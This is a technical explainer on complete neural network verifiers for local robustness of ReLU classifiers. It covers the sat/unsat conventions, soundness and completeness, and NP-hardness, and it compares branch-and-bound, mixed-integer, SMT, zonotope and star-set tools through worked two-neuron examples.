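# Choosing a complete neural network verifier for local robustness: which tools count as state of the art and why

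## What a complete verifier decides

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. Much of it concerns a weakness of classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of several classes. A change to an image too small for a person to care about can cause a classifier to assign the image to a different class. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a limit on the size of the change, and tries to prove that no adversarial example lies within the limit. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier always produces either a proof or an adversarial example.

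### The property and the query

A classifier f takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel values, and computes one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Let y be the label of x, and let the perturbation radius ε be the largest change allowed to any single coordinate. The inputs x′ within that limit form the ε-ball around x in the ℓ∞ norm (geometrically, a box). The network is locally robust at x if

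f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every class j ≠ y and every x′ in the ε-ball around x.

The difference on the left is the margin of y over j. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reduces the condition to the sign of one number, the smallest margin over all rival classes and all inputs in the ball.

Definitions of local robustness differ in small ways that can change a result. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early complete verifier of that name, requires only that every x′ receive the same class as x. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) takes y to be the true label, so an input the network already misclassifies fails at once. Certified accuracy follows this second convention. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies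 correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. Tjeng and colleagues also restrict the ball to valid inputs, which for images means every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Authors disagree on whether a tie between two scores counts as a violation.

A verifier works on the negation of the property. It looks for a counterexample, which is an x′ in the ball for which some rival class j has f_j(x′) ≥ f_y(x′). The answer to the query is "sat" (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and "unsat" if none does. The yearly verification competition VNN-COMP uses the same convention, and its specification files describe the counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). "Unsat" therefore means that the property holds, although newcomers easily read it the other way round.

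A sat answer comes with a concrete input, so anyone can check it by running the network on that input and looking at the predicted class. An unsat answer is a claim about every point in a continuous region. Testing cannot establish such a claim, so the user has to rely on the verifier's reasoning and its handling of floating-point error.

In an early example, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check the robustness of one network at five points, with five radii at each. The network came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and had five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. At the first point, Reluplex found counterexamples for radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025 and 0.01. The largest safe radius there is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05, and further queries could narrow that range by bisection. At the fifth point, the network was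 robust at all five radii. These results are local, so a proof at one point does not establish robustness at another.

### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is sound if its unsat verdicts are always true. It is complete if it is sound and, given unlimited time, returns a proof or a counterexample for every query. An incomplete verifier is sound but may return "unknown" however long it runs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier never returns 0.

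The "unknown" comes from approximation. Incomplete verifiers enclose the set of outputs that the network can produce in a larger set that is easier to compute, and the larger set may contain violations that the network itself cannot reach. A toy case shows the effect. Take a single input t, with x = 0 and ε = 1, and suppose that the margin over the only rival class is

1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

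Each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, so bounding them separately gives a margin of at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't prove the network robust. But the two neurons can never both equal 1, and the true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust. With 0.8 in place of 1.5, the same method gives a bound of −1.2. The true minimum is then −0.2, and t = 1 is a counterexample. The bound is negative in both cases, so a negative bound is not enough to determine whether a network is robust.

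Tools often combine methods. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in VNN-COMP 2026, first runs an adversarial attack, a heuristic search for a counterexample. If the attack fails, it uses bound propagation, which passes guaranteed lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. It returns unsat if the bounds suffice to rule out a counterexample and unknown otherwise. SuperSimple is therefore incomplete, even though it can return every verdict a complete tool can. SobolBox, another entry, samples the network's outputs and optimises over them, and it returns unsat when the range it has found excludes a violation. An unsat verdict is a proof only if the tool is sound, and SobolBox's developer describes its unsat verdicts, in Ladner and colleagues' report, as high-confidence but unsound.

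| Kind of tool | Unsat | Sat | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier, unlimited time | Yes, a proof | Yes, with a counterexample | Never |
| Complete verifier, time limit | Yes, a proof | Yes, with a counterexample | When time runs out |
| Incomplete verifier, bounds only | Yes, a proof | No | When the bounds are too loose |
| Incomplete verifier plus attack (SuperSimple) | Yes, a proof | If the attack succeeds | When both steps fail |
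| Adversarial attack alone | No | If the search succeeds | When the search finds nothing |
| Unsound tool (SobolBox) | Yes, but not a proof | Yes, with a counterexample | When the analysis is inconclusive |

Some papers define completeness differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property, regardless of how it answers for false ones. They note that an attack that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete by this definition. A survey by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, likewise describes a complete verifier as one that raises no false alarms but may miss violations. Both definitions treat completeness as independent of soundness, so a tool that approves everything would count as complete. Someone choosing a verifier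 therefore needs both properties.

"False positive" is just as ambiguous. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formally verified explanations of a network's decisions, explains soundness as "no false positives", where a positive is a certificate. Meng and colleagues use "positive" to mean an alarm, so in their terms the same guarantee is "no false negatives". Katz and colleagues apply "sound" to both verdicts, sat and unsat. When a paper calls its verifier complete, it is worth checking whether the paper also claims soundness and what the verifier returns when it fails.

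### Why a complete method exists for ReLU networks

The structure of networks built from linear layers and ReLUs makes exact answers possible. A ReLU either passes its input z through unchanged (active) or outputs zero (inactive). Many neurons stay in one state throughout a small ball around x. A neuron is always active there if the lower bound on z is at least zero, and always inactive if the upper bound is at most zero. The remaining neurons, whose input can take either sign within the ball, are called unstable.

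If n neurons are unstable, there are at most 2^n activation patterns, because each unstable neuron has two states. Within one pattern, the state of every neuron is fixed, so the network is a linear function of the input, and the conditions that hold the neurons in those states are linear inequalities. Finding the smallest margin over one rival class within that pattern is therefore a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints and can be solved in polynomial time. With k classes, at most (k − 1) · 2^n linear programs cover the entire ball. If every minimum is positive, the answer is unsat. Otherwise, any point that attains a minimum of zero or less is a counterexample.

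The toy network has two unstable neurons, so it has four possible activation patterns. When t ≥ 0, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, and the margin is 1.5 − t, with a minimum of 0.5. When t ≤ 0, the states swap and the margin is 1.5 + t, again with a minimum of 0.5. The patterns with both neurons active or both inactive occur only at t = 0, where the margin is 1.5. The margin is therefore positive in all four patterns, which settles the query that the separate bounds left open.

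The argument also applies to other piecewise linear layers, such as max pooling, but not to smooth activations such as the sigmoid, which have no finite set of linear pieces. The argument implies that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of piecewise linear neurons stays below a fixed bound, as *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows.

The exponent depends on the number of unstable neurons, which can be far smaller than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues counted them in classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, at ε = 0.1. A convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs had on average about 312 that were possibly unstable. Two other networks shared an architecture with 4,804 ReLUs and differed only in how they were trained. The one with about 121 unstable neurons took 3.5 seconds per image on average, while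 the one with about 546 took 136 seconds.

Even 2^121 is roughly 2.7 × 10^36, too many patterns for any tool to check one at a time. Practical verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the query into parts and uses bounds to discard whole groups of patterns at once. On the network with 121 unstable neurons, the solver that Tjeng and colleagues used explored fewer than two nodes of its search tree per image on average, with a median of zero.

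### Why it can still take too long

Such pruning has no guarantee of success. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Their proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each a choice among three literals (variables or their negations). Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression

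1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

then equals 1 if at least one of the literals q₁, q₂, q₃ is true and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds up the results for all m clauses, and its value can reach m only if a single assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches m would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the original proof, so the result stands. The NP-hardness argument used a device to force real-valued network inputs to behave like true and false, but the device did not quite work. The argument that the problem is in NP relied on guessing a counterexample, without showing that the guess has a manageable size. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Their repair implies that whenever a counterexample exists, there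 is one short enough to write down and check efficiently. Nobody knows of a similar guarantee for proofs that no counterexample exists.

NP-completeness describes the worst case and is little help in predicting how long a particular query will take. In the ACAS Xu tests, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness at the fifth point for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a radius of 0.1 at the same point on the same network. A larger radius generally leaves more neurons unstable.

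In practice, users set a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues observed in 2017 that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries. With 1,200 seconds per image, on an MNIST network with just 500 ReLUs, their verifier established a violation for 14.36% of the test images and robustness for 69.19%, leaving 16.45% unresolved. An incomplete verifier from earlier work had certified 372 of the images on which the complete one ran out of time. Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the same complete verifier hit its limit on only 0.31% of images with a 107,496-ReLU network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

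Raising the time limit lets a complete verifier answer more queries, whereas a method that computes only one bound gains nothing from more time if that bound is too loose. The extra time needed can still be impractical, even with faster tools. De Palma and colleagues call the assumption of completeness unrealistic in practice for large models because modern verifiers routinely enforce timeouts, and Kaulen and colleagues write that hard properties often remain infeasible within reasonable compute budgets. An undecided input counts as uncertified even though it may well be robust, so a reported certified accuracy depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as on the network.

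Adversarial attacks and randomised smoothing often appear alongside verification results, but they establish different things. An attack can refute robustness but never prove it. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.4, the standard attack PGD (projected gradient descent) showed that the error under perturbation was at least 39.22%, while Tjeng and colleagues' verifier found that it was exactly 48.98%. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input and certifies the winning class, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability and applies to the voting classifier, not to the original network.

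There are many verifiers for ReLU networks. VNN-COMP 2026 alone lists thirteen tools, though not all are complete. Even two complete verifiers can leave different queries unresolved on the same network under the same time limit. The user has to decide which verifier to run on their network, and what evidence would justify that choice to someone who must rely on the verdicts.

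## How the leading verifiers reach a verdict

Most of the leading verifiers for ReLU networks use some form of branch and bound. They differ in how they compute a lower bound on the margin, what they split, and what information they reuse from one part of the query to the next. A margin with two neurons is enough to show most of these differences.

### A margin with two neurons

Take a network with one input x, which may lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and suppose that the margin over the only rival class is

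m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x).

The neurons P and Q have inputs p = x + 0.5 and q = x. When x is below −0.5, both neurons are inactive and the margin is 0.1. Between −0.5 and 0, only P is active, and the margin rises from 0.1 to 0.6. It stays at 0.6 for positive x. The true minimum is therefore 0.1, so the network is robust.

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest way to look for a proof. It stores a centre μ and a radius r for every value in the network. For a linear layer with weights W and bias b, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, give the update as

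μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r.

In the example, p lies in [−0.5, 1.5] and q in [−1, 1], so ReLU(p) lies in [0, 1.5] and ReLU(q) in [0, 1]. The margin then has centre 0.1 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.35 and radius 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, so its lower bound is −0.9. As in the earlier toy network, the bound is loose because interval bounds don't capture that both neurons depend on the same input.

### Linear bounds and their slopes

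α,β-CROWN, which came first in VNN-COMP 2026, starts from bounds that keep the dependence on x. The underlying method, CROWN, comes from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and chooses the lines separately for each neuron. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

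The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen freely.

A lower bound on the margin needs the lower line wherever a ReLU has a positive weight and the upper line wherever the weight is negative. P has weight +1. Q has weight −1, and its upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. Substituting both gives

m(x) ≥ 0.1 + α(x + 0.5) − (0.5x + 0.5) = (α − 0.5)x + 0.5α − 0.4.

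The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its minimum over [−1, 1] lies at an endpoint and equals 0.5α − 0.4 − |α − 0.5|. The bound is −0.4 for α = 1 and −0.9 for α = 0, and the latter is no better than the interval bound.

In a deeper network, CROWN makes the same substitution layer by layer, moving backward from the output. At each layer it holds a linear function of that layer's values that never exceeds the margin. It replaces the ReLUs with lines, multiplies by the weight matrix and obtains a linear function of the layer before. At the input this function has the form a·x + c, and its minimum over the ε-ball around x₀ is

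a·x₀ − ε‖a‖₁ + c,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The lines depend on l and u for every unstable neuron, and CROWN can find those by treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output.

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, so a verifier can tune the slopes freely and stop at any point without losing soundness. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tune them by gradient steps, a technique now known as α-CROWN. In the example, the bound rises at a rate of 1.5 as α goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls at a rate of 0.5 after that, so α = 0.5 gives the best bound, −0.15.

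Earlier verifiers computed such bounds by linear programming. They kept both lower constraints on each ReLU, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, along with the upper line. In the example, the minimum of this linear program is also −0.15, reached at x = −0.5, where the relaxation allows ReLU(q) to be 0.25 although its true value is 0. Xu and colleagues explain that the best α always gives the same bound as the linear program when both use the same l and u. On deeper networks α-CROWN can do better, because optimizing the slopes in early layers also tightens l and u in later layers, which the linear program has to treat as constants. Xu and colleagues report that the gradient method is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program.

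In the example, −0.15 is the best result any convex relaxation can give when it treats P and Q separately. A proof therefore needs either a split or a fact that links the two neurons.

### Splits and the multipliers β

Suppose the verifier splits on Q. In the branch q < 0, ReLU(q) is 0, and taking α = 0 for P gives m(x) ≥ 0.1. In the branch q ≥ 0, ReLU(q) equals x, and taking α = 1 for P gives m(x) ≥ 0.1 + (x + 0.5) − x = 0.6. Both bounds are positive, so the verifier returns unsat. Splitting helps partly because each branch can use a different slope for P.

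Splitting on P works less well. In the branch p ≥ 0, ReLU(p) equals x + 0.5, so m(x) ≥ 0.1 + 0.5x. Minimising this bound over [−1, 1] gives −0.4 at x = −1, which is outside the branch, because the calculation uses the neuron's state but leaves out the corresponding condition x ≥ −0.5.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring the condition back with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for moving a constraint into the function being minimised. Since x + 0.5 is never negative in this branch, subtracting β(x + 0.5) for some β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, and the result is still a valid lower bound:

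0.1 + 0.5x − β(x + 0.5) = (0.5 − β)x + 0.1 − 0.5β.

With β = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.15, the exact minimum of 0.1 + 0.5x over the points in the branch. In the branch p < 0, the multiplier term changes sign, and the best bound is again −0.15.

In a full network, each split neuron adds one such term to the coefficients during the backward pass, so the asymptotic complexity of a pass does not change. Gradient steps tune α and β together. Wang and colleagues prove that, with l and u fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints.

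The multipliers also expose contradictory splits. Suppose a branch requires both q ≥ 0 and p < 0, which no x can satisfy. Without multipliers, the margin is 0.1 − x and its lower bound is −0.9. No neuron remains to split, so the search cannot continue. Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound with plain linear bounds is incomplete for this reason, and their tool falls back on linear programming to detect empty branches. With a multiplier of 1 on the condition p < 0, the bound becomes 0.1 − x + (x + 0.5) = 0.6, which is positive, so the branch is verified. Raising the multipliers on both conditions together increases the bound without limit, which indicates that the branch is empty.

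Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per property. The following figures are for the Base network. All three methods use the same rule to choose which neuron to split.

| Method | Mean time (s) | Mean branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming in each branch | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN, linear programming as fallback | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
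| β-CROWN | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |

The figures for the older methods come from their own papers, so differences in hardware account for part of the gap.

Branching can matter far more than the initial bound. In the same study, CROWN alone proved robustness for 1.0% of 200 test images on one adversarially trained MNIST network, taking 0.1 seconds per image. β-CROWN with branching proved it for 70.5%, taking 21.1 seconds per image on average. An attack had shown that at most 76.5% of the images could be proved robust.

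### Choosing what to split

Splitting on Q finished the proof in one step, while splitting on P left both branches at −0.15, no better than the bound before the split. Verifiers therefore use extra computation to choose which neuron to split. A widely used rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's top few candidates, computes actual bounds for each split, and picks the best. On the Base network, switching from BaBSR to FSB cut β-CROWN's mean time from 226 to 118 seconds and its timeouts from 6% to 3%.

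A verifier can also split the input box. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN cuts the box into smaller boxes, which tightens the linear bounds. This works well when a network has only a few inputs, as many controllers do. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split neurons instead. α,β-CROWN can split inputs or neurons, and Ladner and colleagues also list an extension, GenBaB, that branches on nonlinear functions other than ReLU.

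The verifier can stop and return sat as soon as it finds a concrete input with a negative margin in any branch, even if other branches are unresolved.

### Why this suits GPUs

All branches share the same network weights and differ only in their bounds l and u, slopes α and multipliers β. A GPU can therefore run the backward pass on many branches in one batch, using the same matrix operations as in network training. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes processing thousands of subproblems in parallel, and the α,β-CROWN tutorial mentions tens of thousands of boxes when the tool splits inputs. A linear programming solver gains little from a GPU because it works through a long sequence of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

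Dividing time by branches in the table above gives about 2.3 seconds per branch for the method based on linear programming and less than half a millisecond for β-CROWN. A verifier that processes branches thousands of times faster can use a somewhat looser bound in each and still finish sooner.

Memory limits the batch size. Xu and colleagues used batches of 400 for the Base network and 200 for the other two. The advantage is also smaller when the search tree has too few branches to fill a batch, for example when the first bound comes close to a proof.

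### Mixed-integer programming and cutting planes

Mixed-integer programming takes a different route to a complete answer. It is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers for it have existed for decades. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable ReLU with input z, output y and bounds l ≤ z ≤ u as

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a either 0 or 1.

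If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z, so the neuron is active. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and the neuron is inactive. In each case one constraint has no effect, because u or −l is large enough that the constraint always holds. This is called the "big-M encoding" because such constants are traditionally called M.

The size of the constants matters because the solver first lets the variable a take any value between 0 and 1. Some earlier verifiers used one symmetric constant, M = max(−l, u), in both places. For neuron P, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the relaxed encoding then allows outputs up to 0.75 at p = 0, where the true output is 0. With separate constants, the largest allowed output is 0.375.

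Tight values of l and u therefore make the problem easier. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with intervals, then use linear programming only for neurons whose state the intervals don't determine. They also calculate l and u only over the ε-ball. In an ablation on the MNIST network with about 121 unstable neurons, they calculated l and u over all valid images instead. The mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, excluding an hour of initial computation shared by all images, and the mean number of search nodes rose to about 650.

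Mixed-integer solvers owe much of their strength to cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is an extra inequality that holds for every true solution but excludes some points that the relaxation allows. The example has a very effective one. Since p is always larger than q and ReLU never decreases,

ReLU(p) ≥ ReLU(q).

Adding this inequality gives m(x) ≥ 0.1 without any split. It excludes the point x = −0.5 with ReLU(p) = 0 and ReLU(q) = 0.25. Lines drawn for one neuron at a time cannot represent a relation between two neurons.

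In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noted that the best GPU verifiers timed out on some queries that a generic mixed-integer solver settled fairly quickly, sometimes without branching. Their method, GCP-CROWN, extends the backward pass to accept cuts, which can be any linear inequalities over the inputs, outputs and binary variables of neurons in any layers. Each cut has its own multiplier, much as a split constraint does. A mixed-integer solver on the CPU generates the cuts with its own branching switched off, while the GPU does the branching. Zhang and colleagues report that this method solved every query in the oval20 benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it proved twice as many queries as the best tool of VNN-COMP 2021.

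The mixed-integer solver then becomes the weak point on large networks. BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), obtains cuts from the verifier's own search tree instead. If the verifier has proved that a branch with neuron i active and neuron j inactive is safe, no counterexample can have that combination, so the inequality aᵢ − aⱼ ≤ 0 can exclude it from every other branch. Such a cut may exclude valid inputs, but only ones already proved safe. The paper reports that BICCOS solves benchmarks to which earlier cutting-plane methods could not scale.

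α,β-CROWN includes both kinds of cut. For smaller networks it can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, with l and u taken from α-CROWN.

### Clipping the input region

After the split on P, the verifier still used the range [−1, 1] for Q in the branch p ≥ 0. That range is wider than necessary because the branch contains only x ≥ −0.5. Implementations keep the old ranges because a large network has far more hidden neurons than outputs, and recomputing l and u for all of them in every branch would take too long.

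Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, recover much of the lost tightness cheaply. Their relaxed clipping takes a linear constraint on the input and shrinks the box to the smallest one that still holds every point satisfying the constraint. In the branch p ≥ 0 the box becomes [−0.5, 1]. The upper line for Q is then (2x + 1)/3, and the margin satisfies

m(x) ≥ 0.6 + x − (2x + 1)/3 = (x + 0.8)/3,

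which is at least 0.1 on the new box. In the branch p < 0 the box becomes [−1, −0.5], Q is inactive throughout, and the bound is again 0.1. With clipping, the poor choice of split still leads to a proof.

The output bound also supplies a constraint. Any counterexample has a margin of zero or less, so every lower bound on the margin must also be zero or less at that point. With α = 1, the bound before any split is 0.1 + 0.5x, so a counterexample would need x ≤ −0.2. On the box [−1, −0.2], Q is inactive and the margin is at least 0.1, which completes the proof without a split. The optimised slope α = 0.5 gives the constant −0.15, which rules out no part of the box, so the tightest bound is not always the most useful one for clipping.

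A second algorithm, complete clipping, tightens the bounds of individual neurons under the constraints without changing the box. For a single constraint, this means maximising a concave function of one multiplier, which sorting solves exactly. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, against 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi limited to ten iterations. Relaxed clipping needs even less computation, since the verifier only has to re-evaluate stored linear bounds over the smaller box. For one network with three hidden layers, that took 0.3 seconds per branch, while a full recomputation could take 10 seconds.

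The paper reports up to 96% fewer subproblems. Its slides, also by Zhou and colleagues, attribute that figure to lsnc, a benchmark on the stability of neural controllers, so it does not predict the reduction for image classifiers. Fewer subproblems also do not always mean less time. In a chart of three benchmarks, complete clipping shortened the total run time on two but lengthened it on the third from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping reduced the time on that third benchmark to 1,194 seconds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the method was added to the competition version of α,β-CROWN in 2025.

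### Learning from conflicts: NeuralSAT and Marabou

NeuralSAT builds on SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. It treats the state of each unstable neuron as a logical variable, true when the neuron is active. After choosing some states, it computes bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is possible, it uses conflict-driven clause learning, which records a clause that prevents the search from trying the responsible combination of states again. Pairing a SAT solver with a numerical checker is the standard design of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which handle formulas that mix logic with arithmetic.

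In the example, NeuralSAT might first try setting Q to inactive. The bound of 0.1 rules out a counterexample, so NeuralSAT learns the clause "Q is active". Under that clause the bound is 0.6, which also rules out a counterexample. No assignment remains, so NeuralSAT returns unsat.

Clause learning becomes useful in larger networks. Suppose the search has fixed the states of twenty neurons when it reaches a conflict, and only two of those states were needed to cause it. A clause ruling out that pair of states applies whatever states the other eighteen are in, while plain branch and bound may have to prove the same fact again in many parts of the tree. The cuts in BICCOS record similar facts as inequalities. NeuralSAT's developers also say that it needs no parameter tuning, which would help users who are not experts in verification.

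Marabou is the successor to Reluplex and also belongs to the SMT family. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, the classical method for linear programming. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. In a search for a point with m(x) ≤ 0, it might reach x = −0.5 with an output of 0 for P and 0.2 for Q, which makes the margin −0.1. The true output of Q at that point is 0, so Reluplex changes Q's input or output, restores the linear equations and continues. It splits a neuron into its two states only after several repairs, so it can settle some queries with very few splits.

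Marabou keeps this delayed splitting and adds stronger bound propagation and parallel search. The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change, but that comparison predates Marabou. Marabou did not enter VNN-COMP 2026, so that year's results give no direct comparison either.

### Zonotopes: PyRAT and CORA

PyRAT and CORA push a set of values forward through the network instead of passing a linear function backward. The set is a zonotope, which describes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables that range between −1 and 1. Because neurons share these variables, a zonotope keeps some of the dependence between neurons that intervals lose.

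Let e₁ stand for x in the example. The usual construction encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new variable for the gap between them. This gives

ReLU(p) → 0.5625 + 0.75e₁ + 0.1875e₂
ReLU(q) → 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃

and therefore a margin of 0.4125 + 0.25e₁ + 0.1875e₂ − 0.25e₃. The smallest possible value is −0.275. Most of the dependence on e₁ has cancelled, so the result is much better than the interval bound of −0.9. It equals the CROWN bound with α fixed at 0.75, so it falls short of the −0.15 that an optimised slope achieves.

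Splitting the input at 0 proves the right half without further splits, because e₁ cancels there and the margin is exactly 0.6. The bound on the left half is −0.15, because the parallel lines allow ReLU(p) to be negative. Splitting the left half again at −0.5 completes the proof. The forward method gives looser bounds, but it computes l and u for every neuron in a single pass, whereas the backward method needs a separate calculation for each.

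PyRAT combines several types of zonotope. Its developers write in Ladner and colleagues that it splits inputs on smaller networks and problems, and splits neurons and uses a GPU on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits inputs and neurons together and processes the resulting zonotopes in GPU batches. It also repeatedly narrows the region that could contain unsafe inputs, which is similar to clipping with the output bound. Besides the robustness of single predictions, CORA can analyse a network that controls a physical system over time, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance.

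### Star sets: nnenum and NNV

A star set resembles a zonotope whose variables must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities. These inequalities let the verifier compute a ReLU network's outputs exactly. When a set contains both positive and negative inputs to a neuron, the verifier splits the set at zero and adds the matching inequality to each part.

In the example, P cuts [−1, 1] at −0.5, and Q cuts only the right part, at 0. The margin on the three resulting sets is 0.1, 0.6 + x and 0.6, so the verifier obtains the exact range from 0.1 to 0.6. No input produces the fourth activation pattern. On a real network the number of sets can double at each unstable neuron, and checking them takes many linear programs.

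Both tools therefore try coarser methods before exact analysis. nnenum works through several levels of abstraction, including zonotopes, and runs on a CPU. NNV first samples inputs in search of a counterexample. It then tries a loose approximation, a tighter one and finally exact star sets. Exact analysis can return every counterexample instead of just one, which shows how large the unsafe region is. If the constant in the example were −0.1 instead of 0.1, exact analysis would return the whole interval from −1 to −0.4. NNV also offers a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique, which scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

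### How the tools compare

These families overlap. Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a GPU. α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming in places. The last column of the table is an inference from the methods and the developers' descriptions, and no single experiment has tested all of these tools.

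| Tool | Bounding method | What it splits | Networks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Backward linear bounds with optimised α and β, plus cuts and clipping | Neurons or inputs | Convolutional and residual image classifiers; small controllers through input splitting |
| NeuralSAT | Bound propagation with linear programming | Neuron states, with learned clauses | Varied ReLU networks, especially where nobody will tune the tool |
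| PyRAT | Several types of zonotope | Inputs on small networks, neurons on larger ReLU networks | Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks |
| CORA | Zonotopes in GPU batches | Inputs and neurons together | Small and medium classifiers; networks that control physical systems |
| nnenum | Zonotopes and star sets | Sets, at unstable neurons | ReLU networks with few unstable neurons, on a CPU |
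| NNV | Star sets, from approximate to exact | Sets, at unstable neurons in exact mode | Smaller networks and controllers, or cases that need every counterexample |
| Mixed-integer solver | Linear relaxation of the big-M encoding, plus cuts | Binary variables for unstable neurons | Small ReLU networks, or larger ones trained to have few unstable neurons |
| Marabou | Simplex with bound propagation | Neurons, after repeated repairs | Small ReLU networks, including properties other than robustness |

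## Checking that a tool is complete for the network at hand

A paper's claim that a verifier is complete usually applies to one mode of the tool and one kind of network. The tool may also have faster modes that can return "unknown", and it may accept networks for which nobody has shown that its search always terminates. The check therefore starts with the network's layers and the mode the tool will use on them.

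### Layers that preserve exactness

The argument for exact answers on ReLU networks needs every layer to be linear or piecewise linear. More layers qualify than the name "ReLU network" suggests. Tjeng and colleagues count fully connected, convolutional and average-pooling layers as linear, along with the shortcut connections of residual networks. Batch normalisation and dropout also become linear once training is over. For max pooling, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, use the identity

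max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b,

so a tool built for ReLUs can treat the layer exactly. The input region must also be a union of polyhedra, a condition that the ℓ∞ ball meets.

The argument does not hold for sigmoids. PyRAT's enclosure of a ReLU is exact once the neuron is stable, but its enclosure of a sigmoid has an error term on every interval because no part of the curve is straight. Halving a short interval cuts the gap between the curve and a straight line to roughly a quarter, but no number of halvings removes it. α,β-CROWN can tighten its bounds by branching on such functions through GenBaB, but the branches never become linear programs that a solver could solve exactly.

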